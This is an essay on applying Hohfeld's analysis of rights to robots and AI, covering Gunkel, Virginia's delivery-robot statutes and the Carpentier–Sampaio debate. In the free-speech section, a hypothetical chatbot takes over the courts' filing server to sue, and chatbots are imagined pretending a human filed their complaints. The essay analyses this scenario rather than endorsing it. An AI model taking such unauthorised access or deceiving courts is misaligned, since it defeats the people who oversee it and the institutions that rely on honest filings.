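# Hohfeld's analysis of rights applied to robots and AI systems

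## Hohfeld's four kinds of right

The Hohfeldian analysis of rights sorts the legal relations that people call "rights" into four kinds: claims, privileges, powers and immunities. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld set it out in two articles in the *Yale Law Journal*, in 1913 and 1917. Parts of it echo Jeremy Bentham and other predecessors, but Hohfeld's version is by far the most widely followed account of the form of rights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*. Hohfeld wrote about landowners, innkeepers and railway companies. Lawyers and philosophers, including David Gunkel in *Robot Rights* (2018), now use the analysis to ask which rights a robot or an AI system could hold, and against whom.

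Hohfeld (1879–1918) studied at Berkeley and Harvard, practised law in San Francisco for a year, and taught at Stanford and then at Yale. He died at 39, during the influenza pandemic, having published only a few law review articles. His 1913 article is among the most-cited law articles of all time, according to the annotated edition, *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*. He meant it for students, but both students and professors have found it difficult.

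### The trouble with "right"

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that lawyers tried to reduce every legal relation to "rights" and "duties". They also confused legal relations with the physical facts behind them, so that "property" could mean a plot of land in one sentence and the owner's legal interest in it in the next. He called such terms "chameleon-hued words". The danger was that a judge might start an argument with one meaning and finish it with another.

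His main example is *Quinn v. Leathem*, a 1901 House of Lords case about a trade union's boycott of a butcher. Lord Lindley said that the plaintiff was at liberty to earn his living in his own way and to deal with anyone willing to deal with him. He then called this liberty a right, and concluded that its correlative was a duty on everyone not to prevent its exercise. Hohfeld objected that the butcher's liberty means only that he breaches no duty by trading, which does not establish that other people have a duty not to interfere. Whether to impose such a duty is, in Hohfeld's words, "a question of justice and policy". There may be good reasons to impose it, but a court has to give them.

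### Claims, privileges, powers and immunities

Hohfeld thought formal definitions of the basic relations were unsatisfactory, if not useless, so he arranged the relations in a scheme of correlatives and opposites and then worked through cases. Later writers supplied formulas. The formulas here are adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) to name both parties to each relation.

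A claim is a right in the strict sense. X has a claim that Y do A if and only if Y has a duty to X to do A. For example, if X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off. The claim and the duty are the same relation, described from X's side and from Y's. A can be refraining from something, such as entering the land.

X has a privilege, which many authors call a liberty, to do A as against Y if and only if X has no duty to Y *not* to do A. For example, X's privilege of walking on X's own land is the absence of a duty to stay off it. X can have that privilege and also a duty to walk there, for instance after promising Y in a contract to do so. When X has a privilege to do A, Y has no claim that X not do A. English had no word for this lack of a claim, so Hohfeld called it a "no-right".

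Hohfeld used his distinction between rights and privileges in his own career. When Yale hired him away from Stanford, the terms gave him, after a year, a "right" to a permanent post at Yale and the "privilege" of returning to Stanford. Yale would then have a duty to employ him, but he would be under no duty to stay.

X has a power over Y if and only if X can change Y's legal relations by X's own act. Often X's own relations change too. Y then has a liability, which in Hohfeld's sense means being open to the change and has nothing to do with paying damages. Suppose A posts a letter offering to sell B some land for ten thousand dollars. B can now bind both of them by posting an acceptance. Until B does so, A has no duty to hand over the land, only a liability to come under that duty. Hohfeld reckoned that if the land is worth fifteen thousand dollars, B's position is worth about five thousand.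 A liability can also be welcome. The owner of a watch can abandon it, which gives everyone else the privilege of picking it up and the power to become its owner by doing so.

Hohfeld distinguished this legal power from the physical ability to do the necessary acts and from the privilege of doing them. A landowner who has contracted with Y never to sell to Z still has the power to sell to Z, but has no privilege against Y to do so, because the sale would break the contract.

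X has an immunity against Y if and only if Y lacks the power to change X's legal relations. Hohfeld called this lack of power a disability. An ordinary neighbour cannot sell X's land, so X has an immunity against the neighbour. A sheriff with a court order to sell the land to pay X's debts can sell it, so X has a liability to the sheriff. Hohfeld used tax cases to show that such distinctions could be worth money. In *Phoenix Insurance Co. v. Tennessee* (1895), one company's charter granted "rights, privileges, and immunities" and a later charter left out "immunities". The United States Supreme Court gave weight to the omission because "immunity" was the clearest of the three words for an exemption from tax.

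| X holds, against Y | Correlative: Y has | Opposite: X does not have |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that Y do A | Duty to X to do A | No-right that Y do A |
| Privilege to do A | No-right that X not do A | Duty to Y not to do A |
| Power over Y's legal relations | Liability to the change | Disability to make the change |
| Immunity from a change by Y | Disability to make the change | Liability to the change |

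Claims and privileges determine what each party must, may or must not do. Powers and immunities are one level up and determine who can change those claims and privileges. A ship's captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck gives the sailor a duty to scrub it and ends the sailor's privilege of leaving it dirty. There can be higher levels too, since an admiral may have the power to take away the captain's power to give orders. Philosophers also call privileges and powers "active" rights, because they concern the holder's own acts, and call claims and immunities "passive" rights.

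Writers now call the four relations "Hohfeldian incidents". In his 1913 article, Hohfeld wrote of "jural relations" and "conceptions". Some writers credit him with the word "incidents", but the closest the article comes is a quotation from a Maine judge about the "rights, privileges and powers incident to ownership". The term is still useful, because most everyday rights consist of several incidents at once.

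### Rights against the world

Each of Hohfeld's relations holds between exactly two parties. This is true even of property, although a landowner seems to have a single right that everybody keep off. If A owns a plot named Blackacre, A has one claim against B that B not enter, another claim against C that C not enter, and so on for every other person. Hohfeld renamed such rights "multital" in the 1917 article. Sreenivasan (2024), in *Rights in Rem and the Multital Ménagerie*, quotes his definition of a multital right as one of "a large class of fundamentally similar yet separate rights".

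Hohfeld divides A's right to keep others off the land into separate claims, one against each other person. B can trespass without C or D doing anything wrong, so B's duty must be separate from theirs. The claims must also be separate because A can let C and D onto the land and keep the claims against everyone else. Since each relation holds between a particular pair of people, strictly speaking A cannot transfer any of them to a buyer. When A sells the land, A's relations end and matching ones begin between the buyer and everyone else.

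The land itself is not a party to any of these relations. According to a heading in the 1917 article, listed in the contents of the book edition, *Fundamental legal conceptions as applied in judicial reasoning*, a right of this kind is not a right "against a thing".

Property theorists have attacked this part of the scheme more than any other. James Penner objects that it demands far too much knowledge, because people would have to know who owns each thing they come across before they could know their duties. Sreenivasan doubts that this follows, since a man about to drop an anvil from a bridge knows that he owes it to the people below not to, without knowing who any of them are. In case Penner is right, Sreenivasan also proposes adding a rule of inference that if an owner has a claim of this sort against one person, the owner has it against any other person as well. Newman (2017), in *Hohfeld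 and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, argues that Hohfeld failed to account for how useful the ordinary distinction between rights against the world and rights against particular people is for thinking and setting norms. Both criticisms concern how people understand and apply property rules. Neither refutes the practical lesson that a right against everyone can have exceptions, so one has to check whether it holds against each person separately.

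### Owning a laptop

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses ownership of a computer to show how the incidents combine. Suppose that Ana owns a laptop.

Ana has a privilege of using her laptop, since she owes nobody a duty not to. She also has a claim against each other person that they not use it. The privilege and the claims govern what people may do with the laptop. She also has powers over the claims. She can waive one of them by lending the laptop to a friend, who then has a privilege of using it while everyone else's duty stays in place. She can give up all of them by abandoning the laptop, or sell it and so make someone else the owner. She also has immunities, because other people cannot waive or cancel her claims or sell the laptop without her consent. A thief can physically hand it to a buyer but has no legal power to end her ownership.

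Every incident has limits. Ana has no privilege of using the laptop to break into someone else's computer, and her immunity may not apply if the state needs the laptop as evidence in a criminal case. One incident can also protect another. For example, a constitutional immunity could prevent a law from abolishing her power to sell the laptop.

The laptop is only the object of these relations. Ana's duty not to damage a neighbour's laptop is likewise owed to the neighbour. Giving a machine rights of its own would make it a party to such relations, holding at least one incident against somebody.

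### A privilege without protection

Ana has both a privilege of use and a claim against interference, but the two need not occur together. Hohfeld showed this with an example from the jurist John Chipman Gray, who had written that he had a right to eat shrimp salad he had paid for, even though it always gave him colic. Hohfeld found two sets of relations in the remark, privileges to eat the salad and claims that other people not interfere.

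Hohfeld then separated the privilege from the claim. Imagine that A, B, C and D own the salad and tell X that he may eat it if he can, but do not agree to leave him alone. X now has the privilege of eating the salad, so he wrongs none of them if he does. But he has no claim against A's holding on to the dish, so A does not wrong him by gripping it so tightly that he cannot reach the food.

In a second version, X owns the salad and has contracted with Y never to eat it. X has lost the privilege of eating it as against Y but kept that privilege as against everyone else. X still has a claim that Y not eat the salad, so someone can keep a claim after losing the privilege that usually goes with it.

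Lord Lindley's reasoning fails to distinguish a privilege from a claim. A statute that permits someone to do something gives that person a privilege. Other people have a duty to accommodate the activity only if the law also creates a claim against them.

### Who can be a party

One limit of the scheme for machines is that Hohfeld's relations hold between persons, and his illustrations assume that those persons are human. Among the facts that create a contract, he listed that "each of the parties is a human being". He explained powers in terms of facts under the "volitional control" of human beings. In a footnote he discussed Gray's example of a local rule that a constable may kill any dog without a collar. On Hohfeld's reading, the rule gives the constable a privilege by removing a duty the constable would otherwise owe to the dog's owner, and the dog is not a party to the relation.

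This does not show that Hohfeld deliberately excluded non-humans. In the same article he discusses insurance and railway companies that hold immunities from tax, without asking how a company can hold anything. He did think that the notion of a corporation could be broken down into relations between persons, which might mean that the holders were ultimately human beings.

The second limit is that the table contains no test for who qualifies as a party. Replacing X with "robot" in any row produces a well-formed statement, but that statement may be false or have no legal effect. Refinements of the scheme do not supply a test either. In a footnote to his added rule, Sreenivasan excludes those "without moral personality" from the people against whom an owner has claims, but he does not define moral personality there.

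The table also doesn't show which incidents count as rights. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that if a city council has no power to award someone a pension, that person has an immunity against receiving one. Nobody would call this immunity a right. Philosophers use theories of what rights do for their holders to decide which incidents count as rights and who can hold them. The two main theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are the will theory and the interest theory.

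On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over another's duty. Hart described the holder as "a small scale sovereign", who can insist on the duty or waive it. In Hohfeld's terms, every right then includes a power over a claim. The theory fits promises and property well, but it fits badly with rights that nobody can waive, such as the right not to be enslaved, and it leaves infants, animals and comatose adults without any rights. Some will theorists reply that a parent or guardian can exercise the control on the holder's behalf, but they have struggled to explain, without arguing in a circle, why the right belongs to the infant and not the guardian. To hold rights under this theory, a machine would have to be able to decide whether to insist on a duty or waive it, and to express that decision.

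The interest theory holds that rights protect interests, and that holders need not be able to assert or waive their rights, so infants and animals qualify easily. But rights and interests don't always match. A woman may badly want the lottery to pay out on her husband's winning ticket, but she has no right that it pay him. A judge has a right to sentence a convict to life in prison, but no interest of the judge's could justify that right. It would be hard to show that a machine has interests at all, meaning that things can go better or worse for it. In Joseph Raz's version, the most widely cited, X has a right if X can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of X's well-being is reason enough to hold another person to a duty. Anyone who applies this version to a robot therefore has to argue separately that a robot is the kind of thing that can have rights.

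## Gunkel's Robot Rights and the delivery robots of Virginia

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, uses Hohfeld's scheme in *Robot Rights* (2018) to divide the question of robot rights into separate questions about each incident. A right consists of one or more incidents, so someone can propose a single incident for a single kind of machine without proposing any others. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, Gunkel (2020) writes that many people take "robot rights" to mean "human rights for robots" and reject the idea immediately, a mistake he considers common in the press and in academic writing.

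Gunkel's example is domestic social robots, among which he counts Amazon's Alexa. Two French lawyers, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, proposed that these robots have a right to privacy, in order to protect the family's personal data. Gunkel describes this right as "the claim to privacy or the immunity from disclosure", and points out that a robot could have it without having the right to vote.

A claim and an immunity would protect the robot's data from different people. If the robot has a claim, other people have a duty to it not to copy its recordings. A burglar who copies them or a manufacturer who listens in breaches that duty, but a court with the power to order disclosure could still use it. If the robot has an immunity, the court lacks that power. The immunity doesn't protect against the burglar, who needs no legal power to copy a file.

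It is less clear why the robot should hold either of them. The purpose is to protect the family, so on the interest theory the family looks like the natural holder. On the will theory the holder is whoever can waive the claim, which is unlikely to be Alexa. Naming the robot as the holder might still be practical, because its recordings mix the data of everyone in the house and one claim attached to the machine would cover everyone. Gunkel does not choose between the two theories. He thinks nobody can resolve that debate, and that it matters more to see how each theory frames the question.

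### Can robots have rights, and should they?

Gunkel uses David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" to separate whether robots *can* have rights, which depends on what robots are, from whether they *should* have rights, which depends on what people ought to do. Answering yes or no to each question gives four combinations, and Gunkel (2019) raises objections to all of them in *The Other Question*.

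Some people hold that robots cannot and should not have rights because they are tools. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems will remain products of human behaviour and decisions, however independently they operate. Gunkel replies that studies of human–robot interaction contradict the view that robots are tools, because people do not respond to social robots as they do to mere tools. This reply is weak, since people also name their cars, and that does not show that a car can hold a right.

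Others hold that robots can have rights, or soon will be able to, and should have them once they can. In 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel predicted that the morality of AI systems would become a highly significant issue when they equalled human intelligence. Gunkel objects that this view only postpones the decision and that it derives an "ought" from an "is". A defender can easily answer the second objection by adding the missing premise, for instance that people ought to protect anything that can suffer.

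The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks that robots could have rights but should not. She argues that it may be possible to build a machine that meets the usual requirements for moral standing, but that this does not make building one necessary or desirable. Gunkel calls this an "abstinence only" policy and objects that it would make people give up robot companions and would legitimise a new form of slavery. The slavery objection seems to apply only if somebody ignores Bryson's advice and builds the machines anyway.

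Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots, defends the remaining combination. Robots are far less complex than animals, but people react to social robots somewhat as they react to animals, and Darling argues that this is a reason to protect the robots. She borrows from Kant, who opposed cruelty to animals because it corrupts the person who is cruel. Gunkel objects that her argument makes moral status depend on changeable human feelings and protects robots only for the sake of people.

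Gunkel's alternative draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the encounter with another comes before any knowledge of what the other is. On this "relational" view, moral status depends on a thing's relation to us and how we respond to it, and its inner properties do not have to come first. In the Sentience Institute's interview *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), he compared robots with mountains and waterways, which feel nothing but which people still have responsibilities towards. He also said that current robots have no interests. Gunkel admits that Levinas was thinking of human beings, so the theory has to depart from him to include robots. A bigger difficulty is that Gunkel's objection to Darling seems to apply to his own view too. If status depends on how people respond to a robot, he needs some way to tell a good response from a sentimental one.

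In the same interview he gave a much simpler answer to the "can" question, which was that a legislature only has to pass a law that gives robots rights. Virginia's legislature may have passed such a law.

### What the Virginia Code provides

Virginia passed its law on delivery robots in 2017, and FindLaw describes it as the first in the United States. It made it possible to operate Starship Technologies' six-wheeled robots, which TechNewsWorld likened to coolers. They weighed about 40 pounds and travelled at 4 miles an hour. The legislature amended the law in 2020, and it now covers machines of up to 500 pounds without cargo.

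The July 2026 text of the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* gives a delivery robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian under the same circumstance", subject to the section's requirements. A neighbouring section, *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths*, repeats the rule with "duties" in place of "responsibilities". The neighbouring section also requires the robot to yield to pedestrians, so the robot does not have equal standing with them.

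Hohfeld's terms distinguish the legal effects of these provisions. Each position in the table belongs to either the robot or its operator, depending on how one reads the law.

| Position | What it covers | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Using sidewalks and crosswalks, or the side of a road with a limit of 25 mph or less if no sidewalk is available | The public and the authorities |
| Claim | That drivers give way at a crosswalk where they would have to give way to a pedestrian | Each driver |
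| Duty | Yielding to pedestrians, obeying signals, not blocking public rights of way, staying within 10 mph | Pedestrians and the authorities |
| Immunity | Local governments cannot ban the robot from the roads it may use, and in general cannot tax, license or register it | Counties, cities and towns |
| Liability | Local governments can ban the robot from designated sidewalks and crosswalks | Counties, cities and towns |

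Permission to use the sidewalk would create only the privilege. The comparison with pedestrians adds the claim.

These provisions do not give the robot any power to make a contract, waive a claim or settle a dispute. When a robot enters a crosswalk, approaching drivers come under a duty to stop, just as they do when a traffic light turns red. Hohfeld tied powers to human volition, and by that standard the robot is no more exercising a legal power than the light is. Its movement is an event to which the law attaches a consequence.

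In practice, the duty to yield may have little effect. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, found that pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robot kept its course. Some robots honked or played a recording asking people to let them pass, but they steered quietly around dogs, signs and other robots. The study calls this pattern "robot privilege", but it is not a privilege in Hohfeld's sense, because in Virginia the pedestrian has a claim that the robot yield and the robot has no claim that the pedestrian step aside.

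The Code also regulates the robot's operator, which it defines as an entity, or its agent, that controls or monitors the robot's navigation and operation. A human agent must be at least 16. Customers who order a delivery are not operators, and neither are businesses that only dispatch one. Each robot must have a unique number and a visible means of identifying its operator, whereas the Code of Virginia's *Electric personal delivery devices* (2017) required a plate with the owner's name and contact details. The operator must carry at least $100,000 of general liability insurance for the combined operations of its robots. Anyone who uses a robot to commit a crime is criminally liable.

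Other states have copied the idea. The West Virginia Code's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* gives robots a pedestrian's rights and duties and, in the same sentence, requires them to yield. Pennsylvania's wording is stronger. Its vehicle code classifies the robots as pedestrians, with three exceptions, according to Yeadon Borough's *Personal Delivery Devices Now Permitted in Pedestrian Areas and Roadways*.

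### The robot or its operator

In a later paper, "The Rights of Robots", Gunkel cites the Virginia law to show that rights need not be human rights. He adds that the legislature was not trying to settle whether robots are persons or have moral standing. Joshua Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida, takes a similar view of the law. Basbøll's *The Virginia Incident* reports that Gunkel and especially Gellers were blunter on Twitter, where they cited the law as proof that "we already have robots with legal rights".

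Thomas Basbøll, a blogger trained in science and technology studies, disagrees with both of them. He compares the robot to a plank that someone carries along the sidewalk. If the plank hits a passer-by on the head, the person carrying it, not the plank, has breached a duty. Similarly, a driver who runs over a delivery robot violates the operator's right. Basbøll reads the sentence about the robot's rights as a figure of speech, and supports this with the Code's rule on electric bicycles, which gives an electric bicycle "or an operator" of one the rights and duties of "a bicycle or the operator of a bicycle". Read literally, that rule would mean that ordinary bicycles already have rights, which nobody believes.

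The rest of the Code gives Gunkel less support. The section on sidewalks gives "a person riding a bicycle" the rights and duties of a pedestrian, and the next sentence gives the same rights and duties to "a personal delivery device". The Code of Virginia's *Riding bicycles, electric personal assistive mobility devices, electric power-assisted bicycles, mopeds* likewise gives a driver's rights to "every person riding a bicycle". The drafters evidently knew how to name a person when they wanted to, which helps Gunkel. But a simpler explanation is that a bicycle has a rider present and a delivery robot does not, so the machine was the obvious thing to name in a rule about who goes first at a crosswalk.

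In *Rights for Robots*, Gellers (2021) asks under what conditions some robots might be eligible for rights, and points to non-humans that already have them. Ecuador's 2008 constitution has a whole chapter on the rights of nature, and New Zealand has recognised rights of the Whanganui River. These cases show that lawmakers can grant rights to non-humans and tend to be explicit when they do, whereas Virginia has only a couple of sentences in its traffic rules.

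Basbøll first summarised his opponents as saying that delivery robots have rights to operate in Virginia. Gunkel rejected the summary, and for a few days in August 2022 the two seemed unable to agree on what they disagreed about. On 28 August Basbøll published a statement that he and Gunkel both endorsed. Gellers was not a party to it. Gunkel holds that the robot itself has a pedestrian's rights and responsibilities, so that legal relations exist between drivers and robots just as they do between drivers and people. Basbøll holds that the law gives rights only to the owners of robots, and that the relevant relation is between the driver and the operator.

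### What a court would have to decide

An ordinary accident would not settle whether a driver owes the duty to the robot or to the company that owns it. If a driver ignores a crosswalk and crushes a robot, the driver has breached a duty on either reading, and the company can sue for the damage to its property. The court would have no reason to choose between the two readings.

A court would have to decide whether the robot has claims if somebody sued in the robot's own name. The driver would argue that a device cannot be a plaintiff, and Basbøll predicts that the court would dismiss the case immediately. Basbøll would be right if the court held that the device has no claims and that the Code's wording is shorthand for the operator's claims. If the court held only that a device cannot appear in court, the question would remain open, because an infant cannot conduct a lawsuit either and still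 has claims.

A settlement would be a better test. Suppose the company releases the driver from all claims in return for payment, and a guardian acting for the robot sues anyway. If the release bars the suit, the company controls the claim, which on the will theory makes the company the right-holder. If the suit can proceed, the robot has a claim of its own. Basbøll's reading would also need some refining, because his half of the joint statement refers to owners in one sentence and operators in another. When one company leases robots from another, a court would have to choose between them.

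Basbøll cites no decided case on either side and expects none to arise. The legislature hasn't clarified the wording either. As of July 2026, the section's history lists only the acts of 2017 and 2020, which both predate the dispute.

### The comparison with corporate rights

In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, the design researcher Jelle van Dijk and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale reject the idea of robot rights altogether. They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They think the closest legal analogy is corporate rights, which have strengthened companies at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. They fear that companies will program their products to claim a right to be left alone by the state, and so escape responsibility for the harm those products do.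 Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) also compares robot rights to corporate personhood. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) adds that courts already have to look behind companies to the people who use them for fraud, and that a similar shield for AI would make the problem worse.

Delivery robots were an early example in this argument. After San Francisco restricted them in 2017, *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) asked whether a ban might infringe the robots' rights to use public space. Birhane and van Dijk answered in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020) with the case of Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who described in October 2019 how a Starship robot had blocked the curb ramp and trapped her on the road. They wrote that worrying about the robot's rights in such a case is "like protecting the gun instead of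 the victim".

Virginia's law does not openly shield companies in the way they fear. A robot that blocked a ramp would break the rule against blocking public rights of way. The operator must be identifiable and insured, and the insurance requirement would make little sense if operators could not be liable for what their robots do. But the law gives victims little protection. The $100,000 insurance minimum covers all of an operator's robots together, although it does not cap what a victim can recover. The criminal provision applies to someone who uses a robot to commit a crime and does not mention accidents. Breaking the sidewalk rules carries a civil penalty of at most $50, and the section does not specify who pays when the robot fails to yield.

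The choice between Gunkel's reading and Basbøll's could matter to a victim. If the robot itself has the duty to yield, a company could argue that the robot, not the company, breached it. A court would probably reject that argument because of the insurance rule. Still, the risk that a company could use the robot to avoid liability comes from giving the robot duties, while Birhane and colleagues criticize giving it rights.

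Their claim about who benefits is stronger. Virginia cities cannot tax delivery robots or require them to be registered, and that immunity is worth money to companies but does not benefit the robots. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) called such state laws a boon to the delivery robots of Amazon and FedEx. Cities such as Pittsburgh pushed back, and most of the opposition came from pedestrian and accessibility advocates and unions.

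Gunkel's comments on the pedestrian laws in the Sentience Institute interview work as a partial reply to this paper, though he did not have it in mind. He described rights as a tool for fitting different things into a shared space, and said that the twelve states with such laws had not decided whether robots are persons. This answers the argument that machines are the wrong kind of thing to have rights, at least for legal rights, because a legislature can give robots a place in traffic without a theory of what they are. It does not answer the complaint about who profits.

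Gellers comes closer to that complaint, writing in a forum comment that rights are "a two-way street" and bring responsibilities, perhaps including some for the companies that make the machines. Hohfeld's scheme doesn't guarantee that a right-holder has responsibilities, because the duty that corresponds to a claim falls on the other party. Virginia's operators have to carry insurance and identify themselves only because the legislature imposed those duties separately.

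## Free speech for a chatbot, and what each kind of right requires

The rights a delivery robot might have mostly concern right of way at crosswalks. Mathieu Carpentier, a legal scholar at Toulouse, considers a more ambitious right in *Which rights?* (2024), freedom of speech for a chatbot. He imagines a country called Fredonia in the 2150s, whose constitution gives rights to humans, animals and AI systems. They do not all have the same rights, but humans and AI systems both have freedom of speech. AI systems have no legal power to bring lawsuits, so humans often sue on their behalf. Civil cases in Fredonia consist entirely of electronic filings, and the judge never meets the parties or their lawyers.

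A new president then cracks down on speech and bars chatbots from answering prompts on a wide range of topics. One chatbot gets access to the courts' filing server, teaches itself to file a complaint, and files one. The judge has to decide whether to accept it.

"Freedom of speech" could cover up to four incidents here, and Fredonia's chatbots do not have all of them.

| Incident | What it would give the chatbot | Does the chatbot have it? |
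|---|---|---|
| Privilege | It has no duty to the state to stay silent | Yes, until someone validly removes it |
| Claim | The state and private parties have a duty to it not to stop it from answering | Yes, since people can sue over interference |
| Immunity | The government cannot take away the privilege or the claim | Only if the constitution binds the president |
| Power | It can start a lawsuit by filing a complaint | No, only humans can |

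The immunity matters most for the crackdown. If the president has no power to change the chatbots' rights, the ban has no legal effect and the chatbots may keep answering. Otherwise, they have lost the privilege, and a lawsuit that relies on it will fail whoever files it.

Carpentier is more interested in the power to sue. If the judge rejects the complaint because a human should have filed it, the chatbot has an incentive to pretend next time that a human did, and future judges won't be able to tell. AI systems will then enforce their own rights in practice, even if unlawfully. If the judge accepts the complaint, they can enforce their rights lawfully. In Hohfeld's terms, though, only the second ruling gives the chatbot a power, which the judge would have to create. The first leaves it with only a physical ability to file. A teenager who forges a parent's signature might fool a court too,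 but the court could dismiss the case on discovering the forgery.

A real country could stop such a ban without giving chatbots any rights. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how in Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025). He thinks a chatbot has no more right to free speech than a toaster. But if the government told people they could not ask the chatbot Grok about Israel, it would violate *their* rights, partly because they have a right to receive information. He compared this to a Supreme Court case about a foreign communist the government had kept out of the country. The foreigner had no free speech rights, but the people who had invited him did. AI companies also have rights, just as film producers do, although a projector has none.

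### Active and passive rights

Carpentier invented Fredonia in a reply to the legal theorist Sampaio, whose paper *I, Robot have rights! Haven’t I?* (2024) asks which of Hohfeld's positions a robot could hold. Sampaio starts from the premise that legal rights and duties exist only because norms create them. An agent can respond to a norm only if it can act intentionally, act for the reasons the norm gives, and understand those reasons, which requires a language.

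Duties, privileges and powers concern what their holder does, so Sampaio concludes that only something with the capacities for intentional action can hold them. Holding a claim or an immunity does not require acting, so it does not require these capacities. Sampaio thinks robots cannot act intentionally. They could therefore hold passive rights (claims and immunities) but not active ones (privileges and powers), and someone else would have to enforce or waive the passive rights for them.

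Sampaio argues that a legislature could not give robots active rights even by passing a law, because a norm whose content is conceptually impossible does not exist, even if enacted. Carpentier calls this the "crazy norms argument" and illustrates it with a law that obliges all physical bodies to take up no space.

Sampaio defines robots as "physical machines that move", which would leave out chatbots. Carpentier objects that movement is irrelevant. People doubt that machines can act because they doubt that machines have mental states, and this doubt applies to ChatGPT as much as to a Tesla. So if Sampaio's argument works, it also covers Fredonia's chatbot. The chatbot could then have a claim against interference and an immunity, but not a privilege of speaking or a power to sue. A claim can exist without the matching privilege, as with the man in Hohfeld's example who contracted not to eat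 his own salad.

### Having a right and exercising it

Carpentier first objects that passive rights require agency too. Someone with a right to education must be able to learn, and someone with an immunity from prosecution must be able to stand trial. He calls this "background agency" and argues that without it, a duty can concern someone but can't be owed *to* them. For example, he has a moral duty to visit his grandmother but doesn't think she has a claim to the visit.

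These examples show only that some rights are pointless for a holder who lacks a particular ability. A newborn cannot act for reasons, but its claim against being hit still has a point. Carpentier is right that a duty concerning someone need not be a duty to them. On the interest theory, though, the duty not to hit a baby is a duty to the baby because it protects the baby's interests, whether or not the baby can act for reasons.

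His second objection is stronger. He argues that a norm can exist even when it is impossible to follow, since a treaty on navigation rights remains valid after the river dries up. Legislatures also routinely give active rights to companies, which have no agency in themselves. Carpentier concludes that a thing has a legal right whenever a norm provides that it does, and he accepts that this could include unicorns and coffee cups.

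In his view, agency is necessary only for "actioning" a right (exercising, waiving, transferring or enforcing it), and others can do this for the holder. If the law gives New Zealand's Whanganui River a right to a clean environment, the river holds that right even though a human has to go to court to enforce it. The river could even have freedom of speech, which somebody would exercise by speaking on its behalf. Similarly, when a chief executive signs a contract for a company, the company has the power to make the contract, and the chief executive has a second power to exercise the first one for the company.

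Carpentier's account describes companies better than Sampaio's argument does. Sampaio has to hold that a company's active rights are not real rights, which is hard to believe when courts enforce them every day. But Carpentier's account leaves some rights with little content. If a human speaks on behalf of a river, it is unclear what the river's freedom of speech adds to the human's own. Carpentier concedes that someone should first work out what the rights are for. Rights for companies keep the economy running and rights for rivers are supposed to protect the environment, but he thinks the purpose of rights for AI is not entirely clear.

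The comparison with companies is older than this exchange. *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017) used Hohfeld's four incidents to define rights, and argued that artificial agents should have rights similar to those of groups such as companies if they meet the same conditions. They would have to be rational, interact with other agents, be fit to be held responsible and qualify as persons. An agent counts as rational here if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent, even if it has no conscious mind.

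Laukyte adds that an agent with a right to make a contract should also have a duty to perform it. This is sensible, but the right and the duty are not correlatives in Hohfeld's scheme, since the duty to perform arises only once a contract exists.

### A robot with no duties

Sampaio's conclusion that robots can hold no privileges also conflicts with Hohfeld's table, in which having a privilege to do something is the same as lacking a duty not to do it. If a robot cannot have duties, it has no duty to stay off a farmer's field, keep a secret or be silent. It therefore has the privilege to enter the field, reveal the secret and speak, and by the same reasoning it has every other privilege.

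One solution is to apply the table only to things that can be parties to legal relations. Nobody thinks a falling rock has a privilege to land on a car. But Sampaio would have to exclude robots only from duties and privileges, because he thinks they could hold claims and immunities.

Even this is not enough, because the farmer is a possible party. The farmer has no claim that the robot stay off the field, since such a claim would give the robot a duty. In the table, the farmer's lack of a claim is a no-right, and its correlative is the robot's privilege. Sampaio would therefore have to say that the farmer has neither a claim nor a no-right against the robot. That is consistent, but "no-right" would no longer mean the lack of a claim, and Hohfeld's pairs of opposites would no longer cover every case.

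Another solution is to change the definition of a privilege. Duarte (2023), in *Rights as formal combinations of normative variables*, faults Hohfeld for assuming that a legal position does not need a norm. If a privilege requires a norm that permits the act, a robot doesn't have a privilege just because no norm applies to it. This is probably Sampaio's best option, since it follows from his premise that norms create all rights. He would have to give up Hohfeld's account of privileges, though he could keep the distinction between active and passive rights.

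One could also accept that the robot holds every privilege, because a bare privilege is worth so little. The robot would not wrong the farmer by entering the field, but the farmer could lock the gate without wronging it. The farmer could still have a claim against whoever sent the robot.

Carpentier makes a different mistake by inferring too much from a privilege. He writes that a no-right "entails in turn a duty not to interfere" with what the holder is free to do. Lord Lindley reasoned the same way, and Hohfeld's salad example shows why the inference fails. If Fredonia's constitution gave chatbots only a privilege of speaking, the government could cut the power to their servers without breaching any duty to them. The lawsuit has a chance only because Carpentier also stipulates that people can sue the state or anyone else who interferes, which means the chatbots must also have a claim. His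 distinction between having and exercising a right doesn't depend on this inference.

### Rights without legal personhood

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki disagrees with Carpentier's view that a norm is enough. He argues in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) that holding a claim normally requires "ultimate value", which roughly means mattering for one's own sake. Infants and animals have ultimate value, but rivers and religious idols cannot hold claims, whatever a legislature declares, because they lack it. Kurki also rejects Gunkel's treatment of "can robots have rights?" as a factual question, because he thinks it is already a moral one.

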